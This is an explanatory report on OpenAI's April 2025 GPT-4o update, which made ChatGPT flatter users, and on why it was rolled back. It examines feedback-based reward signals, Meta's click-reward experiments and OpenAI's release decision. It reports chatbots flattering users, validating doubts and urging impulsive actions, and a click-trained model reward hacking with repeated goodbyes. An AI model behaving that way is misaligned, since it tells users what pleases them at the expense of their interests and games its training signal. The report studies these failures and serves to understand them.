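# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: did the market correct a flattering chatbot?

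## ChatGPT, feedback training and the idea of market correction

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that its chatbot ChatGPT used by default. The updated model praised users so lavishly and agreed with them so readily that people mocked it in public. Within days OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version.

Told that way, the rollback is a familiar story of a firm selling a faulty product, customers objecting, and the firm fixing it. It is hard to say whether this story fits GPT-4o, because a chatbot that pleases its users is in one sense giving them what they want. Even if complaints led to the fix in this case, they might not correct a chatbot that pleases people in ways they don't notice.

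GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. Over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. A person who opened ChatGPT in April 2025 could therefore be talking to a rather different model from the one of a few months before. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not make a point of announcing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

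### How OpenAI adjusts a model after its initial training

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so they train it further in a stage called post-training, which OpenAI repeats in some form for every update.

In the first stage of post-training, the model learns to imitate good responses that people or existing models have written to a broad range of requests. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model a prompt and rates the responses it writes. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

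The ratings combine several reward signals, each of which scores some quality of a response. The qualities OpenAI lists are whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, and changing those weights can change which answer gets the highest rating.

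Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody at the company wants it.

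Thumbs feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that ChatGPT users give to responses, is one way to find out what users like. The April update added a reward signal based on those clicks. A click records how an answer struck someone soon after they read it, but it may not become clear for months, if ever, whether the advice was good.

How strongly people reward agreement is less settled than the invented numbers suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between rival responses. They graded how far each response went along with the user, then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6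 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare models) and only 1.5 in a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries. It was often widest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

The idea that people like flattery and models learn it from them is therefore too simple, but this does not show that thumbs feedback is harmless. None of the three datasets contains ChatGPT clicks. The Chatbot Arena votes probably come closest, since real users picked the answer they preferred. In those votes, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In the five-country dataset, the same kind of claim produced a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even data full of justified agreement could teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

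### Sycophancy, with and without flattery

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, though Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) note in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that the word's meaning remains contested. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term. It gives the popular definition as a tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than tell the truth. Studies have since applied the word widely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, and failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. A definition that covers all of these is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than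 what is true or useful to them.

The words "at the expense of" matter because a model that agrees with a correct statement is not being sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to praise. It measures how much praise a response contains and subtracts the amount warranted by the quality of the user's contribution, given the user's expected ability. By this measure, congratulating a mathematics professor on adding five and five is excessive, though saying the same words to a child is not.

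Sycophancy can show in an answer's wording or, less visibly, in its choice of points. Suppose a man writes that he has sold forty home-made candles to friends this year and asks whether leaving his job to make candles full-time is a good plan. An openly flattering answer might call the idea visionary, tell him that few people have such courage, and urge him to trust himself. Another answer might contain no compliments. It might say that candles cost little to make, that he already has repeat customers, that demand for handmade goods can be strong before holidays, and that he would control his own hours, then remind him to keep records for tax. Every sentence may be true, and nothing in the wording would strike him as absurd, but the answer is slanted because it leaves out that sales to friends are poor evidence of what strangers will buy, as well as the question of how many months his savings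 would last.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues treat sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours, since a model may disagree with a user while praising him too much, or agree with him without any praise. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) applies a similar distinction from research on human conversation to chatbots: flattery is open and exaggerated, whereas ingratiation can consist of conspicuous agreement or a carefully measured compliment. People use both as a deliberate strategy, but the paper attributes them in chatbots to how developers designed and optimised the system. OpenAI described the April update as not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", none of which requires a compliment.

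A friendly tone is not a reliable sign of sycophancy either. Isley and colleagues took human comments telling people they had behaved badly and had a language model rewrite them more receptively, acknowledging the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored markedly higher on common measures of sycophancy. A dry answer, like the one to the candle-maker, can also be slanted.

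### What would count as market correction

Market correction happens when a firm fixes a product defect because customers' reactions hurt its business. It requires five things in order: the product has a defect, customers notice it, they react, their reaction hurts the firm's business, and the fix lasts. If any of the last four fails, the defect stays or comes back unless something other than the market removes it.

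Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the economist's standard account of how dissatisfied customers react. They can exit, which means leaving, usually for a competitor, or use voice, which means complaining to get something improved. Exit is powerful, but a firm that loses customers learns only that something is wrong, not what. Voice gives the firm more information but takes customers more effort, and it matters most when leaving is difficult or there is no good alternative.

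Firms also repair products without any push from customers. Before releasing an update to everyone, OpenAI runs it through fixed sets of test prompts, has staff try it, checks it for safety, and gives it to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of people on the old version. When staff catch a defect because a test fails, or because they think the behaviour is wrong, that is quality control. The trial on a few users is a borderline case, because it consults customers but records only whether they seem content. Courts and regulators can also force a firm to make repairs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), whose authors had held senior technology posts at American enforcement agencies, asked what OpenAI's internal documents showed about sycophancy before the release and who had authorised it. An investigator can demand answers to such questions, while a customer can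 only cancel a subscription. In practice these routes mix, since a firm may tighten its tests because it fears ridicule or a lawsuit, so it is useful to ask which pressure a particular repair depended on.

Even establishing that a chatbot has a defect takes some care. A user who wants an hour of encouragement and knows that is what he is getting has no complaint, but the candle-maker does if he wanted advice and would object on learning what the answer had left out.

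If he does notice, he can take his questions to a rival chatbot or ask fewer of them. He can also click thumbs-down, write to OpenAI, or post the answer online for others to laugh at. Hirschman later took up the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, which is talk among themselves. A joke on social media about a chatbot is horizontal voice, and managers often react to that kind without waiting for a formal complaint.

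Users can report flattery through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but those ratings can also reinforce it. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, a user who enjoys a flattering answer clicks thumbs-up, and if the ratings feed a reward signal, training makes such answers more likely.

Losing customers does not always hurt a firm. Hirschman started from the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though shippers were moving their goods to trucks. The state covered the losses, so managers were not hurt when customers left, and those who left were the ones who might have complained loudest. A chatbot company has different finances, but it loses no fee when a non-paying user leaves. Cancelled subscriptions hurt it directly, as does public embarrassment, which can hurt a firm long before its revenue changes.

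OpenAI can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly by rewriting its system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before every conversation, or by restoring an older model. But the repair has to last, and each later update involves new post-training that could bring the defect back. A repair may also remove the compliments without removing the chatbot's slant towards the user's views.

### Why noticing is the weak point for advice

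Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine as an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner of a car that runs again still cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

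This kind of ignorance seems to affect what customers get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also show that a market can keep experts honest without outside help for customers, but only under restrictive assumptions. Customers must be alike, and diagnosis and treatment must be so closely linked that customers stay with the same expert for both. In addition, either customers must be able to verify which treatment they received, or experts must be liable for inadequate treatment.

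Chatbot advice is much like this, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) places AI systems that give medical, financial and legal advice in credence goods markets. The candle-maker can read every word of his answer, but he cannot tell that a paragraph about strangers and savings is missing. If he resigns and the business fails, he may blame the economy, and if he stays in his job, he never learns what would have happened. The assumptions fit his position badly, because ChatGPT's users differ widely and liability would involve the courts, so the correction would no longer depend on customers alone. Getting a second opinion is easier for him than for the car owner, since asking another chatbot takes a minute, although that chatbot may be sycophantic too.

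Unlike the mechanic in the economists' model, who knows that the part was sound, a chatbot company may not know that an answer was slanted, particularly if it judges its answers partly by what users say about them. In that case, when users miss the slant, the company misses it too, without anyone intending to deceive.

Bad answers are easier to catch in some tasks than in others. A programmer finds out quickly that code does not run. Overt flattery is also easier to catch than bad advice, because the candle-maker needs no knowledge of business to suspect that "visionary" is too strong a word for forty candles. Still, such praise may be most common where other checks are weakest. In 2026 tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9 per cent of its responses on moral reasoning and 0.3 per cent of those on chemistry questions. The tests used constructed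 user profiles, so they do not show how often the model's actual users receive such praise.

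## How rewarding thumbs-up feedback produced flattery

OpenAI published its fullest explanation of the update on 2 May 2025, a week after the rollout ended. It said that engineers preparing an update often test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT carry details about a person from one conversation to the next) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

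OpenAI describes one change most fully, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably made the shift larger.

OpenAI hedges almost every step of this account. It calls the account an "early assessment" and writes "may have", "we believe" and "likely", which is reasonable four days after it began the rollback. To confirm the cause, it would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and it reports no such experiment. It also does not say what the primary signal measured, how much weight each signal carried or how many clicks went into the new one. Outsiders cannot rerun the training without that information, so they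 cannot check the explanation that way and have to rely on the company's word.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had given a shorter explanation, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same statement lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals OpenAI ordinarily uses to teach its models, so it is unclear how much was new in April. Perhaps clicks had previously helped select training examples and only then became a direct score, but OpenAI does not say.

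Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported later that year, in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that teams at OpenAI had examined what went into HH, the internal name for the April update, and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This explanation gives a single cause, whereas OpenAI's own account describes several changes acting together, but in both, user approval counted for too much. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's permission. Their article is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI concluded, but it does not independently confirm that the conclusion was right.

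### A worked example

The simplest way to model the change is with two reward signals. Let P be the score an answer gets from the primary signal, U its score from user feedback, and w the share of the total weight that goes to user feedback. The total reward is then

R = (1 − w)P + wU

Raising w gives user feedback more influence and the primary signal less, which is roughly what OpenAI described.

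The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI released none. Suppose the candle-maker asks ChatGPT whether to leave his job, and it could give either a candid answer with P = 0.8 and U = 0.4 or a flattering one with P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. The candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The totals are equal when w is 0.375, and the flattering answer has the higher total when w is above that.

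Developers usually balance reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the trained model does not give the winning answer every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard formula for the ideal result of this compromise in RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the formula, each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(βR), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. R is the answer's reward, and β is how hard training pushes towards reward.

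With only two answers, training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by exp(β × gap), where the gap is its reward minus the candid answer's reward. Suppose the model gave both answers equally often before this training, and β is 20. A fairly modest increase in the weight w, from 0.30 to 0.45, then moves the gap from −0.06 to +0.06 and raises the flattering answer's share of responses from 23 to 77 per cent.

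Several changes that each look harmless can together make a chatbot much more flattering. If the gap starts at −0.12, the flattering answer appears 8 per cent of the time. If three changes each raise the gap by 0.06, any one of them alone would increase flattery to 23 per cent. A team might accept that in return for better answers elsewhere, or miss it if it had no test for flattery. Adding three increases of 15 points would give a total of about 53 per cent, but two changes together already give 50 per cent, and all three give 77. This is because a step of the same size has the most effect when the two answers are about equally likely.

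Real changes need not add up so neatly. A change to memory, for instance, might affect only users about whom ChatGPT has stored something. Still, the example shows that harmless changes could combine badly, so OpenAI's explanation is coherent and need not be an excuse. But a single change of +0.18 would also raise flattery from 8 to 77 per cent, and a single change is closer to what Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Only the missing experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

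### Why clicks favour agreement

The example assumed that users would rate the flattering answer higher. That depends on which users give ratings, when they give them and what they are able to judge.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that no user has seen, so there are no clicks on them. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from past clicks how users would react. OpenAI does not describe this step, but researchers at Meta do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million examples and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a user would add a heart emoji to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot.

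Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received a heart reaction. The hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. The few users who react may want something quite different from everyone else. A reward model trained on their reactions can apply a preference formed in friendly conversation to requests for serious advice. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often ChatGPT users click, or on which messages, so the same pattern may not hold there.

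A person who rates a single answer also has nothing to compare it with. The candle-maker can judge whether the reply was clear, addressed his question and left him feeling encouraged. If he later finds out the advice was bad, nobody will ask him to change his rating.

Thumbs-down clicks offer only partial protection, because people can dislike a correct answer. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely react well to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter the effect.

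Companies still had a good commercial reason to use clicks. Among new Meta AI users, a thumbs-up rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For hearts, the same difference was associated with 8 per cent higher odds. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot that first day, among other things, but this is still a correlation, and returning to the chatbot is weak evidence that its advice was good.

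### What happened when Meta rewarded clicks

Han and colleagues then tested something close to the worked example on real users. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test, a trial that gives different users different versions and compares the users' reactions.

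| Weight on heart reward | Hearts received, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though the researchers hadn't changed its weight. They attribute this to the limited amount of training: the more of it goes into raising one score, the less remains for the others. OpenAI's primary signal could have lost influence in the same way, without anyone deciding to reduce its weight.

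Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and training reinforced the word. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

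The 28 per cent increase was also small in absolute terms. The change of tone across the whole service raised hearts from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

The experiment is a good but incomplete parallel for the April update. Hearts express affection more than thumbs do, and Han and colleagues measured cheerfulness and helpfulness but not sycophancy, which can occur without a warm tone. The experiment does show that a click-based reward can change a chatbot's personality at a fairly low weight. It also shows that an accurate reward model is not enough. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. It still rewarded pointless goodbyes once the chatbot was trained to raise its scores.

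Another Meta team later advised against using such predictions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up clicks, but judged these predictors "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

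They call one problem delayed feedback. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end, rather than to an early question that clarifies what they need. A model that predicts clicks therefore rates long answers above useful questions. This would seriously hurt the candle-maker, because a sensible adviser would begin by asking how long his savings would last.

Ending bias is the only one of the four that directly concerns flattery. People often click thumbs-up as they leave, when the conversation is full of thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learns to score pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduced the sycophancy problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Their examples, such as wishing someone a good night, are milder than the replies that made users mock the April update.

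The other two biases make the score a poor measure of the answer itself. The ratio of positive to negative clicks varies widely between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. It can also rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the chat. Nie and colleagues base these findings on a small study and don't report how large any of the biases is. They still used predicted thumbs-up clicks as one of several scores for choosing which answers to use as training examples, where a flawed score can do less damage.

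The same paper describes what happened when the team pushed a learned reward too far. Before releasing a version, the team measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's answers to those of the previous one. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent according to the reward model trained on conversations with the public, but only 43.7 per cent according to the one trained on internal conversations. In a seven-day trial, the measure of how regularly people used the characters rose by an insignificant 0.05 per cent, and use among those who did use them fell by 2.9 per cent. Emoji use had also jumped. The team afterwards treated a win rate of 65 per cent as the ceiling and 60 per cent as the ideal.

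Version 12 is weaker evidence about thumbs-up feedback than it might seem, because its main reward came from paid annotators' preferences, with user reactions in a supporting role. It failed because Meta optimized for a learned score beyond the range where that score was reliable. Meta was aiming for engagement, so it could tell something was wrong when engagement fell. OpenAI had no such warning about HH, because users in its trial liked it.

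### When training amplifies agreement

Researchers had linked human ratings to sycophancy well before the update. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding did not show when such a preference would make a trained model more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues work out the conditions. They consider a prompt in which the user has expressed a false belief, and let A equal 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. If training reaches the ideal result described above, then

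change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, exp(βR)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(βR) over the answers the model would have given before training, and Cov is the covariance over those same answers. Because Z is always positive, sycophancy rises when the covariance is positive, meaning that endorsing answers tend to have higher values of exp(βR) than correcting ones, and falls when it is negative.

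The size of the change also depends on how the model answered before training, and a reward that favours agreement does most harm when the model was already inconsistent. The formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of endorsing answers before training. This factor is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user. In the worked example, a gap of +0.06 raised flattery from 50 to 77 per cent. If the model had flattered in only 1 per cent of answers before training, the same gap would have raised that to about 3 per cent.

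For weak training pressure to increase flattery, answers that endorse the user's view must earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under strong pressure, a few endorsing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh many with low ones, so a developer who checked only average scores could miss the effect.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters whose choices trained the reward model. For every pair of an endorsing answer and a correcting one, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters would prefer the endorsing answer, then average the results. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, endorsing answers earn the higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds is positive. If it can represent them only approximately, this conclusion is guaranteed only when the raters' bias is large enough to outweigh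 the error.

So a majority preference for agreement is not enough to make a model more sycophantic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that raters prefer the endorsing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairings out of ten, but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average of the log-odds is then about −0.09, and gentle training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Strong dislike of a few bad endorsements can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the rest. Thumbs feedback may provide less of this protection against sycophancy, because a furious user and a mildly disappointed one click the same button.

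To measure how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The factual answers scored higher on most of the prompts, which suggests that human feedback does not reward agreement across the board.

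They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the theory had predicted, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and rarer where it scored correction higher.

These results may apply only partly to the April update. The result about training applies to any fixed reward, including one learned from clicks, but it assumes perfect optimisation, which no company achieves. The result about raters concerns choices between two answers, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. The tests covered factual errors, while much of what people mocked in HH was praise.

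Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that ratings produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. An independent rater might not hold that belief. ChatGPT's thumbs feedback comes from the people who asked the questions, so this problem applies fully to it if the conjecture is right.

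Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. In the worked example, with the weight at 0.45, a penalty of 0.06 would cancel the flattering answer's advantage and bring that answer back to 50 per cent. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which they concede is hard to build because an answer can support the user's view through what it includes and leaves out. A detector would probably catch an answer that calls the candle business visionary more easily than one that omits the risks.

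### Sources of sycophancy other than clicks

Thumbs feedback was one of several changes in the April update, and some of the evidence points to other causes of the flattery. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar by placing a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model became more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

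The profile's effect shrank to between 1.8 and 3.9 points when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. The figures show that models are sensitive to personal information, which makes it plausible that a change to ChatGPT's memory contributed to the April flattery. They don't measure how often that memory misleads people, because the users were fictional and the researchers generated their messages for the test.

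The same study supports only a limited role for human preferences. In all three of its datasets of human choices, people most often chose between answers that were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement also did not vary consistently with the stakes for the user. The gap in favour of agreeable answers was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in the Chatbot Arena votes (16.3 points against 7.8), but smaller in Anthropic's data (2.9 against 12.5). Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards sycophancy arises in particular combinations of claims, users and instructions to raters. They did not train a model on the choices, so they did not measure how much sycophancy the choices would produce.

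The researchers ran a training experiment with automated judges, which are language models that score answers against written criteria. They asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on criteria that promoted these values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of its answers, compared with 36.93 per cent for one trained on criteria that promoted the opposite values.

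That is a modest difference, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. Randomly picked values had effects in both directions. Still, it means sycophancy can enter through a reward that involves no users. OpenAI has not said whether its primary signal included automated judges of this kind.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question the usual explanation more directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, using the copies that developers had released after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from preferences. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, scores were already at least 92 per cent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2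 percentage points on average.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern inside the models associated with sycophancy. In each model family, the datasets with the four highest averages all came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But the preferred answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones. More advanced models that had themselves undergone preference training wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human preferences.

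These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of them were trained on clicks. The study is also about where sycophancy comes from in general, not why the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people so much more than the version before it. It is relevant because OpenAI's updates also include new supervised fine-tuning. If the newer data in HH contained more flattering examples, which is possible, some of the flattery would have come from that fine-tuning, before thumbs-up feedback had any effect. OpenAI has not published enough about that data to tell.

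A statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives another reason to doubt that the new reward signal was the whole cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the release of HH went wrong, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in place of HH, and GG came before the update that introduced the signal. If Altman was right, rewarding clicks strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

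## Why OpenAI released the update despite internal warnings

Training made HH sycophantic, but OpenAI had several chances to notice before releasing it to everyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on some of its users, who liked HH best. OpenAI then released HH despite the misgivings of staff who had tested it themselves.

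### Tests that did not measure sycophancy

OpenAI used offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, to score mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those on behaviour, "generally looked good". But none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the company later conceded that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch it.

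A model can score well on personality tests and still flatter people. If a test checks only whether an answer is polite, clear and encouraging, an answer that calls a candle-maker visionary will pass. OpenAI hasn't published its personality tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they had this weakness.

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy when it released the update. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had reported the behaviour in all five AI assistants tested. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it. The company also had researchers working on mirroring and on users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not yet made their work part of its pre-launch checks.

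Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what the tests would have shown. The question is fair because much of the early work on sycophancy concerned opinions and facts. One early set of tests, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe, measured how often a model repeated the answer its user preferred. A model could do well on those tests and still praise a poor business plan, so HH might have passed.

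Safety evaluations had more power because a bad result could stop a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, such as a cyberattack. Someone who asks whether to leave a job to make candles has no bad intentions, and might harm himself by following a flattering answer. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, which are obviously risky subjects, but the candle question looks harmless. The company also had some tests for false statements and deception, which it used mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

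In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman (2025) calls it rather naive to treat a model's personality as separate from its safety, given how much people had already discussed chatbots persuading users of falsehoods. She also acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, and that it is easier to predict what could go wrong if a model gives out specific harmful information than if its tone changes.

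### What the testers objected to

The vibe check was the only check that could have caught almost any problem. Experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran this check. A team member told them that HH had felt off, that it was too eager to keep conversations going, and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

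OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

Both accounts could be literally true. Staff might have discussed sycophancy on Slack without entering it as a finding of the formal test, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Each account also has a weakness. OpenAI wrote within days, when admitting that it had ignored an explicit warning would have been embarrassing. The employees spoke months later, when they knew how the release had turned out, and may have remembered their colleagues' doubts as sharper than they were.

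If OpenAI's account is right, the testers noticed a problem but did not identify it, and a better test might have helped them. If the employees are right, the company knew what the problem was and released HH anyway, so a better test would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on it.

The accounts agree on the decision itself. OpenAI says it had to choose whether to act on good evaluations and A/B results or on "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and says this was "the wrong call".

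OpenAI had understandable reasons to release the update anyway. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and that nearly all of them looked strong. He writes that odd behaviour is common in new models and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. Hullman doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality stay stable over time, or that they reveal much about how risky an update is. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had objected to earlier versions that turned out well. If they had done so at most launches, managers would have learned little from one more complaint.

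Critics were less forgiving. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, asked why a company would employ expert testers and then give more weight to users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe check. OpenAI itself describes the vibe check as a way to catch problems that those tests "might miss", so good results on them were a poor reason to set the testers' objection aside.

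### How an A/B test can favour a worse model

In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage and which of two side-by-side answers people prefer. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither they nor OpenAI said how large the difference was, how many users were involved or how long the trial lasted.

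These measures record early reactions, before users know how the advice turned out. They may also enjoy the praise less once they notice that ChatGPT praises everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) point out that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but still lose the company value, because some users leave along the way. Franzen compares flattery to fast food, which people enjoy at each meal even though a steady diet of it harms them.

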